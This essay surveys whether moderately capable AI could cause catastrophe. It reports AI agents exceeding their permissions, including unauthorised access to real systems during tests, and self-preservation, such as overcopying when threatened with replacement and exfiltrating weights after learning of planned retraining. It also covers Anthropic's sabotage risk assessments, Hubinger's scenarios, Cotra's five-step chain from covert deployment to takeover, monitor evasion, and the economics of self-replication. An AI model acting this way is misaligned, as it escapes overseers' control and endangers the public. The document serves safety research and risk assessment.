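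These scenarios are only partly about human-level ability, because the model plans about as well as a person but hacks, persuades and designs proteins much better than anyone. In the first scenario, a few thousand copies do what takes hundreds of millions of copies in Karnofsky's account.

### Shared blind spots and cooperation

Three hundred million copies of one model are much less varied than three hundred million people. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measure the difference with a formula from survey statistics:

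effective team size = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of agents and ρ measures how closely their answers agree, from 0 for independent answers to 1 for identical ones. If ρ stays at 0.5, thirty agents are equivalent to 1.9 independent ones, and adding more agents never raises that figure above two.

Bertalanič and Fortuna gave exam questions to teams of up to thirty copies of fairly small models. On a hard multiple-choice test, thirty copies that debated their answers produced no more variety than one. On mathematics problems, thirty debating copies were equivalent to about 1.8 copies, while thirty that reconsidered their answers independently were equivalent to about 6. Mixing models from different families helped.

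Using models from different companies may not do much to keep a large group of AI systems from making the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The usual figure among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. Better models may not help either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to agree more when they were wrong.

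The formula applies to only part of Karnofsky's argument, because it measures how much independent evidence a team brings to one question, not how much work the team can do. By the same formula, people whose errors correlate at 0.2 can never be worth more than five independent people, yet a company with 100,000 employees gets far more done than five people could, because its employees do different jobs, as copies can too. Shared blind spots would matter more in planning. If one copy misses a fatal flaw in a plan to seize power, the copies that check the plan will probably miss it too. But defenders who use the same model to look for suspicious behaviour may have the same blind spots.

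The view also makes a bigger assumption, that the AI systems would cooperate. Karnofsky argues that systems run by many different companies and governments would not keep each other in check if they shared aims that conflict with people's and were willing to work together. He compares them to rebels, who avoid hopeless attacks and wait for a chance to unite.

A large AI rebellion also risks being exposed by its own members. If each of 300 million copies independently had a one-in-a-million chance of exposing the plot, about 300 would expose it. But copies of one model don't act independently, so perhaps none would expose it, or nearly all would. Systems from rival companies have different training, instructions and monitoring, and before cooperating they would need a safe way to find out which of the others they could trust. Small groups of agents can cooperate, but that is weak evidence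 that hundreds of millions could.

### Dependence on human industry

The copies also need electricity, cooling, repairs and eventually new chips, all of which currently depend on people. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer of the think tank RAND lists four things an AI system would need to cause extinction: the aim itself, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to win people's help and stay hidden for long enough, and the ability to keep running without human support. The last matters because even a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 survivors.

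Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI system in control would not need to cause extinction quickly, since it would have billions of years to do so. It would have that much time only if its computers kept running.

People disagree about how long the AI systems would keep running without humans. Most data centres depend on the public power grid, which might fail within days or weeks if nobody operated it. But solar panels can last 30 years and well-kept chips can last decades, so a very able system with one chip, one panel and two remote-controlled robots might scavenge parts and slowly rebuild. Even if that worked, it would have lost its huge population and would be starting again from a single copy.

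Cotra has proposed a clearer test, self-sufficient AI. In January 2026 she described it in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, as a population of AI systems that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died. They would have to maintain power stations, mine quartz, turn it into silicon, make chips, and build and repair the robots that do this work. She thinks such a population is more likely than not within ten years.

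The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks it will take about 50 years for AI to stop needing humans, and that this may never happen. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he and Cotra disagree mainly about robots and practical knowledge. Lee says that robot hands are still far worse than human ones and that a robot that breaks down every week isn't economical. He also doubts that textbooks contain enough to run a chip factory. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the machines. Cotra expects companies to train AI systems on this unwritten knowledge because doing so will be profitable, and expects more capable systems to work out the rest by trial and error. She also suspects that poor software limits today's robots more than poor hardware does.

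Lee's examples are good evidence that physical industries change slowly. Six years after he wrote that delivery robots seemed about to be everywhere, they still weren't. But the examples are weaker evidence about a world where far more capable AI systems do the engineering.

The number of people AI systems still need may matter more than when they stop needing people altogether. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. If that number fell to a few thousand, willing or coerced helpers might be enough to sustain them. She also thinks AI systems could take over while they still depended on human labour. They would then have a strong reason to keep the workers alive, so this dependence protects better against extinction than against a loss of control.

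### What large numbers can replace

Large numbers help most when many workers can divide a job and check the results quickly. A hundred thousand competent programmers can search a hundred thousand programs for security flaws at the same time. But they can't make a virus grow faster in a laboratory, and they may all fail at a problem that needs an idea none of them would have.

On Karnofsky's argument, AI systems could take over with roughly the ability of a skilled remote worker, rather than ability far above human level, but they would need access to a very large amount of computing power. Running the 300 million copies he describes at once would take about 3 × 10^22 FLOP per second, three times Steinhardt's estimate for all the computers in the world in 2023. That is more than 30 million of Nvidia's H100 chips running at full speed, and Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent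 of about 1.1 million in 2025. More efficient models and new data centres will narrow that gap, but the copies would still need a large share of the world's computing power, and people would have to provide it or fail to notice that it was being used.

The argument therefore gives little support to the idea that a few human-level systems could overpower humanity.

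## The view that moderate ability is enough for a system with inside access

On this view, a few AI systems could cause a catastrophe without overpowering anyone if they already work inside the company that builds the next generation of AI. The company gives them computers, permissions and important work, and its staff rely on the results. A dangerous system then needs only enough ability to do its job and abuse its position unnoticed, which may be much less than it would need to break in from outside.

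### Anthropic's threat model

Anthropic regards sabotage by a moderately capable system with inside access as one of the main ways its own models could contribute to a catastrophe. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, singles out AI systems that are "highly relied on", have "extensive access to sensitive assets" and show "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". Anthropic worries that such systems could carry out sabotage that leads to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". Of the three traits, only the capacity for autonomy and subterfuge is a property of the system itself.

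This definition counts a higher probability of catastrophe as harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives a relative increase of 50% or more as an example. If the chance of a global catastrophe were 4%, a system that raised it to 6% would qualify even if it had hurt nobody. Anthropic therefore lowers the required capability in two ways. It assumes the system has a lot of access, and it counts raising the risk as harm even though a later, more capable system might be needed to cause the catastrophe.

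"Moderate" ability is still considerable. Anthropic considers the threat at least plausible for models about as capable as its own research scientists, who are much more skilled than the ordinary professional. It considers the threat very unlikely if models can't reliably do complex technical tasks and people closely review their work. If models routinely do significant technical work with very little oversight, as senior engineers do, Anthropic considers the threat highly plausible, though the likelihood also depends on the models' goals and on monitoring. Ability lets a system do harm and also gives people a reason to stop checking its work.

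Anthropic expects most of the danger to arise inside AI companies at first, because models there get powerful permissions earliest, could reach large amounts of computing power, and can influence how people train their successors and test them for safety.

### Hubinger's case for sabotage by human-level systems

Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, made a personal case for taking this threat seriously in *Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems* (2024). He was considering models of roughly human ability, well beyond 2024 models but short of superintelligence. He expects most of the direct danger of a takeover to come from more intelligent systems. But he thinks people looking back on a takeover would probably find that things had gone wrong earlier, around the time AI systems began doing most alignment research, the work of making AI pursue the aims its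 developers intend.

He gives two scenarios. In one, a model that runs safety experiments for its developer corrupts the ones that would reveal its own misalignment, so that its successors keep its aims. In the other, a model that US government employees use for everyday office work obtains state secrets and passes them to a rival power. According to Hubinger, both scenarios require the same four abilities:

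- situational awareness, which means knowing where it is running and what its work is for
- planning
- consistency, so that separate copies follow the same plan
- subterfuge, which includes passing up many opportunities to act because the risk of detection is too high.

None of these requires superhuman intelligence. Hubinger thinks even the persuasion in the second scenario need not be sophisticated, since people can be careless with a tool they use regularly. Consistency might also be fairly easy for copies of one model, for the same reason they share blind spots. Subterfuge looks harder because the system has to judge accurately how likely people are to catch it, and many of the agents that Kaddour, Barkan and their colleagues tested were badly overconfident about their chances of success.

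Hubinger also sketched a test for this combination of abilities. A misaligned model plays a war game in which it tries to get a simulated AI company to release it, without being exposed by the company's ordinary safety checks. One copy writes the strategy, and the others have to carry it out without conferring freely. Hubinger would set the difficulty so that most unprepared human teams lose and at least some well-prepared ones win. This defines "human-level" more exactly, as the level of a well-briefed team whose members work in different parts of an organisation and mostly can't talk to one another. He did not expect that anyone could build the full test soon.

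The fictional company in Hubinger's scenarios has weak defences. It relies mainly on people to approve what the model proposes, and it does not monitor the copies inside the government. A model would need more ability to succeed against a better-defended company. Hubinger proposes that once a model proves capable of such sabotage, its developer should restrict even its own use of the model until it can show that this use is safe.

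### What each kind of sabotage would require

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a formal assessment of the threat, concluded that the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025 posed a very low but not fully negligible risk. The models' limits gave strong reassurance about harms that would require long, reliable execution, but less about other harms. Karnofsky, who had earlier made the argument about hundreds of millions of copies, was a co-author, and Hubinger was an internal reviewer.

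In February 2026, Anthropic examined eight pathways by which Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could cause harm. For each one, it estimated how often the model would have to misbehave, which roughly measures the persistence required, and how difficult the hardest single act would be, which measures the ability required.

| Pathway | How often the model must misbehave | Difficulty of the hardest act |
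|---|---|---|
| Doing deliberately poor work across safety research | High | Low |
| Sabotaging a few important pieces of safety research | Low | High |
| Planting flaws in code for later models to exploit | Low | High |
| Corrupting the training data of later models | Moderate | Moderate |
| Copying itself out of the company and operating there | Low | High |
| Running secretly inside the company for a long time | Moderate | High |
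| Sabotaging research at other AI developers | Varies | Varies |
| Distorting decisions in major governments | High | Moderate |

Every rated pathway requires the model either to misbehave constantly or to do something hard. These ratings are rough judgments by the company that sells the model, but they fit the idea that persistence can partly make up for a lack of ability.

Deliberately poor work on safety research is the only threat that requires little skill, so it is the best test of whether modest ability is enough. Anthropic judged that monitoring offered only weak protection against it. The company relied mainly on evidence that the model was not inclined to behave this way, and on a limit to the damage. Because people still took part in every critical stage of the research, Anthropic thought poor work was unlikely to more than quadruple the time needed for a particular experiment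 or safeguard. A fourfold delay would be a serious nuisance but far short of a global catastrophe. Anthropic expected the limit on damage to weaken as its agents did more safety research on their own.

Monitoring makes frequent misbehaviour risky for the model. Suppose that people or automatic monitors notice each misdeed with probability d, and that the chances are independent. The chance that nobody notices any of n misdeeds is then

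(1 − d)^n

If d is 5%, a single misdeed goes unnoticed 95% of the time, a series of twenty 36% of the time, and a series of a hundred 0.6% of the time. Anthropic thought that a handful of unambiguous cases could lead it to withdraw the model from important work or modify it heavily. It also thought that Opus 4.6, which was capable but not fully reliable at tasks that take a specialist hours, would struggle to avoid mistakes that gave it away. However, these figures rest on the optimistic assumption that the chance of catching each misdeed is independent of the others. If the monitors missed the first misdeed for a reason that also applies to the rest, a long series would be much less likely to expose the model.

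### How the rating rose from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic became less able to rely on its models being bad at subterfuge. By February 2026, it had found that Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention when testers told it to. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covered Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model, and examined how well it could keep secrets, reason without showing its reasoning, and act carefully and decisively. Anthropic still rated the risk very low, but higher than for previous models, and wrote that it would have to improve its safeguards faster.

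Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising*). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases, one of which the company found only later that month. In each, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to another organisation's real systems during a security test. The testers had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

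The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had a similar problem in a test of Claude Mythos 5, although it had allowed internet access deliberately. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts from the test when it published the August rating.

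None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe, and the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models. But the models needed no skill to reach the internet, because a mistake or a routine decision had given them access. The four misconfigured tests also show that an organisation may not know what access it has granted. One of those incidents took place in January, and Anthropic did not find it until August. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that Anthropic discovered the first three only after events at OpenAI prompted it to review old tests, and asks whether Anthropic would notice sabotage.

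### How the August assessment breaks down the risk

In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August, the company sorts misalignment into three groups: forms it already knows about, unknown forms that appear across a wide range of situations, and unknown forms that appear only in particular situations. For each group,

risk = chance that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

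and Anthropic adds the three results together. It considers pathways outside its list of eight, and misalignment that somebody engineers deliberately, separately.

Anthropic rates these quantities in words. Known misalignment is certain to occur, because the company has already seen it, but Anthropic expects little harm from it and thinks safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe. It considers unknown, wide-ranging misalignment very unlikely, but is only somewhat confident that safeguards would contain it. It expects little harm from unknown misalignment that appears only in particular situations, though it is less sure of this. Together, these claims implied a very low risk from the eight pathways, but Anthropic settled on "low" because it had become less certain of the claims.

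The multiplication works only if each factor is conditional on the ones before it. Suppose that a form of misalignment has a 5% chance of occurring, that it would cause a fifth of the harm of a global catastrophe, and that safeguards would prevent all but 10% of that harm. The expected harm is 0.1% of a global catastrophe. But Mowshowitz argues that if detection had already missed wide-ranging misalignment, safeguards would probably fail too. If they prevented only 10% of the harm, the expected harm would be 0.9%, nine times as high. He accepts the formula as an accounting identity but doubts that anyone can measure the terms.

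Anthropic's most important claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning skill at deliberately undermining their oversight. The company treats its failure to find serious sabotage as evidence that there has been none, which is sound only if the models could not have hidden it. Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail if this one were wrong. The ability that matters here is therefore quite narrow, and a model that is brilliant at mathematics but can't hide sabotage would pose little threat by this route.

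The August assessment also excludes honest mistakes, which Anthropic had included in its February description of the threat. Mowshowitz objects that much of the harm connected with the Hugging Face attack, which agents carried out during OpenAI's tests, was incidental to the agents' goals. A careless system with enough access can do harm without subterfuge, so the narrower scope may leave out the cases that require the least capability.

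### Reversible and irreversible threats

Anthropic distinguishes threats by whether people could undo the damage. If a model corrupts a safety experiment, staff who find out can repeat the experiment and recheck the model's other work. The sabotage contributes to a catastrophe only if it stays hidden until the company has relied on the false result in a way it can't reverse. The model may have to keep corrupting follow-up experiments for months. If staff have a 5% chance of discovering the sabotage each week, the chance that it stays hidden for a year is only about 7%.

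Anthropic uses the same reasoning to argue that it could contain most reversible threats. A model would probably need many attempts to cause serious harm, many of these would happen where monitors could see them, the monitors would catch at least one, and staff would then repair the damage. Mowshowitz doubts that dangerous acts would stand out from the misbehaviour that developers already detect and tolerate. A company that sees hundreds of small lapses every week may not be very alarmed by one more.

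An irreversible threat can succeed through a single act. If a model copied its weights to a computer outside the company's control, staff who found out the next morning could not get them back, so the model would have to stay hidden only until the copying finished. An escape therefore requires a high level of skill for a short time, rather than the long persistence that reversible sabotage requires.

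To cause a catastrophe, an escaped copy would still need computers, money and something harmful to do with them. In February Anthropic described the stakes of an escape by Opus 4.6 as limited. The August assessment also covered "Model 2", an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Mowshowitz sees no reason to presume its escape would be harmless. He is also not convinced that Anthropic could reliably prevent future models from escaping.

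The other main irreversible threat Anthropic describes is a persistent rogue deployment, a set of agents that run inside the company without people's knowledge or permission. It is less clearly irreversible, because staff who found it early could shut it down. It would become irreversible only if it gained control of the systems staff would use to find or stop it. Until then, it would need to stay hidden for a long time, as sabotaged research would.

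### METR's review

METR's reviewers agreed with the August rating but not with much of the reasoning behind it. Their best guess in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was that the risk in July had been low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They placed less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

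The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions during the company's checks.

METR's reviewers judged the models not capable enough to pose more than a low risk, even though the models could do a good part of a researcher's work. This counts against the view that AI systems are already well past the dangerous level of ability, and a "moderate" capacity for subterfuge may be harder to reach than the word suggests. However, reassurance that depends on limited ability weakens as models improve, whereas reassurance from strong safeguards might have lasted longer.

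### Cotra's chain from a covert deployment to takeover

Ajeya Cotra thinks AI agents could reach that level very soon. In August 2026, after helping to investigate the Hugging Face attack, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence that leading agents would probably be capable of establishing a covert rogue deployment inside an AI company within six months, or by about the end of February 2027. She did not predict a takeover by that date. But she thought such a deployment could plausibly lead to one:

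1. Agents establish a covert deployment inside an AI company.
2. They compromise the systems that should detect and remove it.
3. The company keeps supplying computing power and developing more capable models, which the agents recruit.
4. The company hands over more of its work, until the agents control its operations and the development of future AI.
5. Governments and armed forces come to depend on these systems, and the agents use that dependence to seize power.

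The first agents need only moderate ability, because their more capable successors do the later work, much as in Hubinger's argument. The company also pays for the computers, which avoids the biggest difficulty in Karnofsky's account, where the copies had to find enormous computing power themselves.

An AI company is probably least prepared for the start of a covert deployment. In its February assessment, Anthropic rated the necessary acts as difficult but considered monitoring only a weak protection against them. The risk is serious enough that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Cotra's deadline is less well supported, since she extrapolates largely from one incident. The agents in that incident were also trying to do well on a test, and they would have needed a longer-lasting aim to keep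 a deployment going after it ended.

The agents would need covert skill to compromise the company's detection systems, and in July Anthropic thought its models lacked that skill. They would also face automatic monitors, security controls, code review and reports from Anthropic's employees. An engineer who wonders why a job is running slowly might prompt an investigation. But an error in test settings went unnoticed for months even though nobody was trying to hide it, so a company's defences may be much worse than their descriptions suggest.

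Recruiting new models seems the weakest technical step. Developers can't yet reliably give a model the aims they want, even with full control of its training, and the agents would have to do so in secret. The company's own training might help them, because models trained in similar ways may have similar faults. But a new model with the same faults need not be loyal to the older agents, and might report or ignore them. If each generation had an 80% chance of joining, the chance that five in a row would join would be about 33%.

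There is much better evidence that companies will hand more work to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how far a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, while Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. But managers who delegate the work can still set budgets, change suppliers and switch systems off, unless the company has become as dependent on the systems as Sienicki and Sienicki warn.

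The step from controlling a company to controlling armed force has the least evidence behind it. Governments would have to rely on the compromised developer for things that matter in a conflict, but they could buy from several companies and keep weapons on separate systems. In February, Anthropic cited models' limited permissions in government as one reason to doubt that they could do catastrophic damage there. Armed forces also tend to replace their systems slowly, so the deployment might have to stay hidden for years. If investigators had a 1% chance of finding it each week, it would have about a one in five chance of staying hidden for three years. Cotra expects more capable models to keep strengthening the deployment, which would lower that weekly chance. It would therefore be easiest to find in the first few months, while the agents running it were still moderately able.

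## The view that limited ability is enough for a system that survives and spreads

Some researchers think an AI system that has escaped from its developer could be dangerous without being especially clever, as long as it copied itself faster than people removed the copies. The developer could no longer switch it off, but would also no longer supply it with computers. The system would need to be capable of autonomous replication, which means making and running copies of itself, and paying for or seizing the computers they need, without human help.

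Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months. According to ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), he thought a network of agents linked by malicious software could cause billions of dollars in damage. That much damage would exceed California's $1 billion threshold. Some experts find the much larger claim, that agents could take over the whole internet, far-fetched.

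### The growth condition

Suppose that each copy makes an average of b new copies a week, and that people or accidents remove d copies per existing copy in the same week. If there are N copies at the start, then after t weeks there are

N × (1 + b − d)^t

The population grows if b is greater than d and dies out if d is greater than b.

A system that isn't very good at copying itself might make one new copy per existing copy every two weeks, so b is 0.5, while defenders delete 30% of the copies every week, so d is 0.3. The population would then grow by 20% a week and double in just under four weeks. A hundred copies would become a million in slightly less than a year. If the defenders deleted 60% a week instead, the population would shrink by 10% a week and halve in about six and a half weeks.

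Skill at breaking into computers or earning money raises b, but so does poor computer security. Similarly, d falls if the system is good at hiding or if the computers' owners are inattentive. A mediocre system can therefore spread where defences are poor, even if good defences might wipe out a brilliant one. The system also doesn't have to succeed often. If one attempt in twenty works and each copy makes forty attempts a week, each copy makes two new copies a week, so b is 2, although the 38 failures may alert somebody and raise d.

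The formula holds only while plenty of suitable computers are left. When they run out, b falls, no matter how fast the population was growing.

### The money condition

A copy on a rented computer stops when nobody pays the rent. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the rent for hardware that can run a fairly capable open model at $1 to $2 an hour, or about $170 to $340 a week. A larger model needed hardware at $5 to $8 an hour. Each copy has to earn or steal more than its own rent before it can pay for another.

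Let m be a copy's weekly income, c its weekly running cost and k the cost of starting a new copy. If copies spread only by renting, then

b = (m − c) / k

A copy that brings in $400 a week, costs $250 a week to run and needs $500 to start another has a b of 0.3. If defenders remove 20% of the copies each week, the population grows by 10% a week. But if income drops by 15%, to $340, b falls to 0.18 and the population starts to shrink.

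According to the essay *Personality Self-Replicators*, agents have already tried to earn money through prediction markets, casual online work, new cryptocurrencies and job applications. Many attempts fail and some succeed, though it is hard to separate real successes from hype. The essay predicts that agents will compete well because they can work for much less than a person. However, a customer who wants cheap AI work can usually rent a similar model from an ordinary company, which pushes prices towards the cost of running the model. A rogue copy would profit more easily from work that ordinary companies refuse to do, such as fraud.

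Stealing computing power avoids the cost of renting it but takes skill, and the owner may notice that the machine has slowed down. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, told the Associated Press that an escaped system might pay for its own computers or run on machines whose owners don't know it is there. In both cases, its developer could no longer switch it off.

### What a system has to copy

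Copying the weights of a leading closed model is the hardest way to spread. The system must get them out of its developer's computers and find hardware powerful enough to run them. An agent that runs on openly available weights doesn't have to steal them, because anyone can download them. But it is somewhat less capable, since the best open models are some months behind the best closed ones.

An agent can also copy only its instructions and memory, and rent the model from a company. *Personality Self-Replicators* calls agents that spread this way "personality self-replicators". Its main example is OpenClaw, an open-source program that turns a language model into a long-running agent and became very popular in early 2026. Everything that distinguishes one OpenClaw agent from another is in a few text files totaling about 50 kilobytes. The largest open model in Air and colleagues' study had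 to transfer 119 gigabytes of weights, more than two million times as much.

In the essay's simplest example, a user asks an agent to copy itself to a cloud computing service. While she sleeps, the agent uses her account to rent a server, copies its files there and starts the copy. This is harmless because the user asked for the copy and can delete it. It would become worrying if she forgot about the copy, or if the agent moved to a server that nobody was watching.

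Such an agent can use the best models on the market, but the company that supplies them can cut it off. It can try to switch suppliers, and as open models improve it may not need a supplier at all. For now, this dependence makes personality self-replicators easier to stop than a system that carries its own weights. The essay considers them unlikely to cause a truly catastrophic, let alone existential, outcome, and compares them to computer viruses. It expects them to appear before other AI replicators because they need less skill.

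The essay also predicts that evolution will make these agents better at spreading. An agent that edits its own files passes the changes on to its copies, and the versions that spread most become the most common, whether or not anyone intended it. Hintze (2026) provides some experimental support for this in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, finding that small language models can in principle reproduce and evolve, and that selection improves them. But selection also reduced their mutation rate, and a language model can reduce its own rate to zero, which no organism can do. A lineage that stopped changing might spread well for a while and then fail to adapt to a new defence.

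### Early tests

In 2023, Megan Kinniment and colleagues at the organisation that became METR tested agents built on GPT-4 and Claude on twelve tasks related to autonomous replication. The agents completed only the easiest tasks.

Later models did much better. The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench (2025) divides replication into obtaining resources, getting weights out of a developer's systems, installing them elsewhere and keeping the copies running. In the institute's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the benchmark's 20 groups of tasks. A task counts as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds, so a model with a 7% chance on each independent attempt would also score slightly above 50%. The benchmark also tests each step separately, and a system with an independent 80% chance of completing each of four steps would complete all four 41% of the time.

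In 2025, Xudong Pan and colleagues tested whether AI systems could copy themselves. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 of the 32 systems in that test could produce a working copy from start to finish. One open model, Qwen2.5-32B, succeeded 70% of the time. But Pan and colleagues had already given the systems access to the computer where the copy would run, so replication mostly required moving files and installing software, which a competent system administrator does regularly.

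In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence on models released up to mid-2025. They rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies they assessed had conflicting results. The rating reflects the quality of the evidence, not the probability of autonomous replication, and the best models are now well ahead of those reviewed.

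### Breaking in and copying in a single test

Air and colleagues at the nonprofit Palisade Research combined the steps in May 2026. They told an agent to break into a named computer on an isolated test network, copy an open model and the software it needed to act as an agent onto that computer, and start the copy. A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests. The researchers gave each target one simple flaw and no further defences.

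| Model | Took control of the target | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 33% |

The success rate of OpenAI's models rose over the same period, from 0% with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4. The Claude and GPT models could not reach their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead.

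Against targets this weak, the Claude models had less trouble breaking in than transferring a working copy. Opus 4 took control every time but transferred the weights in only 22% of runs, and most of the copies it transferred never worked. Air and colleagues attribute most of the open models' late failures to interrupted transfers and to agents running out of room for text. Better supporting software could probably fix many of these problems without a more capable model.

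The percentages exclude runs in which the model refused the task. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs, so it produced a working copy in only 7% of all runs. Refusals are weak protection with open models, since a person can train the model not to refuse or describe the task differently.

The copies could also copy themselves. Air and colleagues started Qwen3.6-27B on one machine with a single instruction, and it spread to three more, on three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. Qwen3.5-122B did less well in a longer series of trials, with a success rate of 19% for the first copy, 9% when that copy attacked the next machine and 6% at the third stage.

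Even a 6% success rate could be enough for rapid growth if suitable targets were plentiful. The population grows if each copy makes, on average, more than one new copy before it is detected. Each successful replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. A copy that made one attempt an hour for ten days would make 240 attempts and, at 6%, produce about 14 new copies.

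Few servers on the public internet have the graphics chips that these models need, and most are better defended than the test machines were. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough. They didn't test this, because they gave their agent the address of each target. They also didn't test whether copies could pay for themselves or survive attempts to remove them. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, an AI specialist interviewed in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, described the result as "more a worm with a planner attached", a worm being a program that copies itself from computer to computer without human help.

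### Small models on cheap devices

A system that could run on ordinary household devices could spread to many more machines. In October 2026, two members of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in AI models, warned that systems able to run on devices such as smart ovens and unbranded television boxes might be only months away (Zhou and Freeman, 2026, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*). They expected the copies to double in number every few days and to be hard to shut down, because there would be no central point to switch off.

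In Zhou and Freeman's tests, a model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. An ordinary worm, by contrast, works only on the kinds of device its author planned for. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a more capable open model, completed the whole process in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman calculated that small models would match that ability by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

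*A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports that in one considerably simplified test, GLM-5.2 reached all eight simulated devices in four out of five trials. Anthropic's researchers treated the result as an upper bound because the devices had an unprotected entry point. They also wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

Speed is another difficulty. The team ran a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 connected television boxes, which cost about $55 each. They produced 0.39 tokens a second, or nearly 34,000 a day, which is roughly the number of tokens a person thinks in an hour. At that speed, a model that used as many tokens as GPT-5 does on a task that takes a person an hour would need between three days and a month to finish it. Defenders with ordinary computers could do a great deal in that time.

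But an AI system that copies itself slowly may still survive if people are slow to respond. Many people never update their television box, and few would suspect that it was running an AI model. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) reported that the researchers recommended making devices harder to infect, but also said that people should "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay".

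### Whether a system would try to spread

Zhang and colleagues tested whether agents would copy themselves without being told to. They gave 21 models control of a service running on a cluster of computers and tested each model ten times in each of two situations. In the first, too many users overloaded the service, and starting a few copies of the agent solved the problem. The researchers counted how often each model made more copies than it needed. Qwen-2.5-72b did so in all ten trials, making 66 copies in total, while Claude Sonnet 4 never did and made 20.

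In the second situation, the agent had to keep the service available while an automatic process kept shutting down copies to save resources. Claude Sonnet 4 made too many copies in nine out of ten trials, so its restraint in the first situation was poor evidence of how it would behave in the second.

However, the agents had legitimate control of the cluster, and adding copies is a normal way to keep a busy service running. They were overdoing a permitted action rather than escaping. The closed models' weights also stayed on their developers' servers, so a new "copy" of Claude was another agent calling the same model.

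Zhang and colleagues also suggest that a threat of shutdown can make models ignore limits, but their evidence for this is weak. When they told OpenAI's o4-mini not to use the cluster's resources, it copied itself in two of ten trials. When they added that failure would lead to its replacement, it copied itself in three. The Claude models followed the restriction in both cases or made no more copies than the task required.

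Other tests have produced more deliberate behaviour. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents about a plan to retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out what it took to be its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. In another experiment, three Claude agents with conflicting instructions about the same software used self-replicating malware against one another, according to SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*. By the end of 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had reported no spontaneous attempts at replication in its tests, although its measure of models' ability to replicate had risen from 5% to 60% in two years.

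A population could start even if very few agents were inclined to copy themselves. If only one agent in a million copied itself without permission, and its copies kept the instructions or memories that led it to do so, nearly every member of the resulting population would have the same tendency. A person could also tell an agent to spread, in which case the agent would need no inclination of its own.

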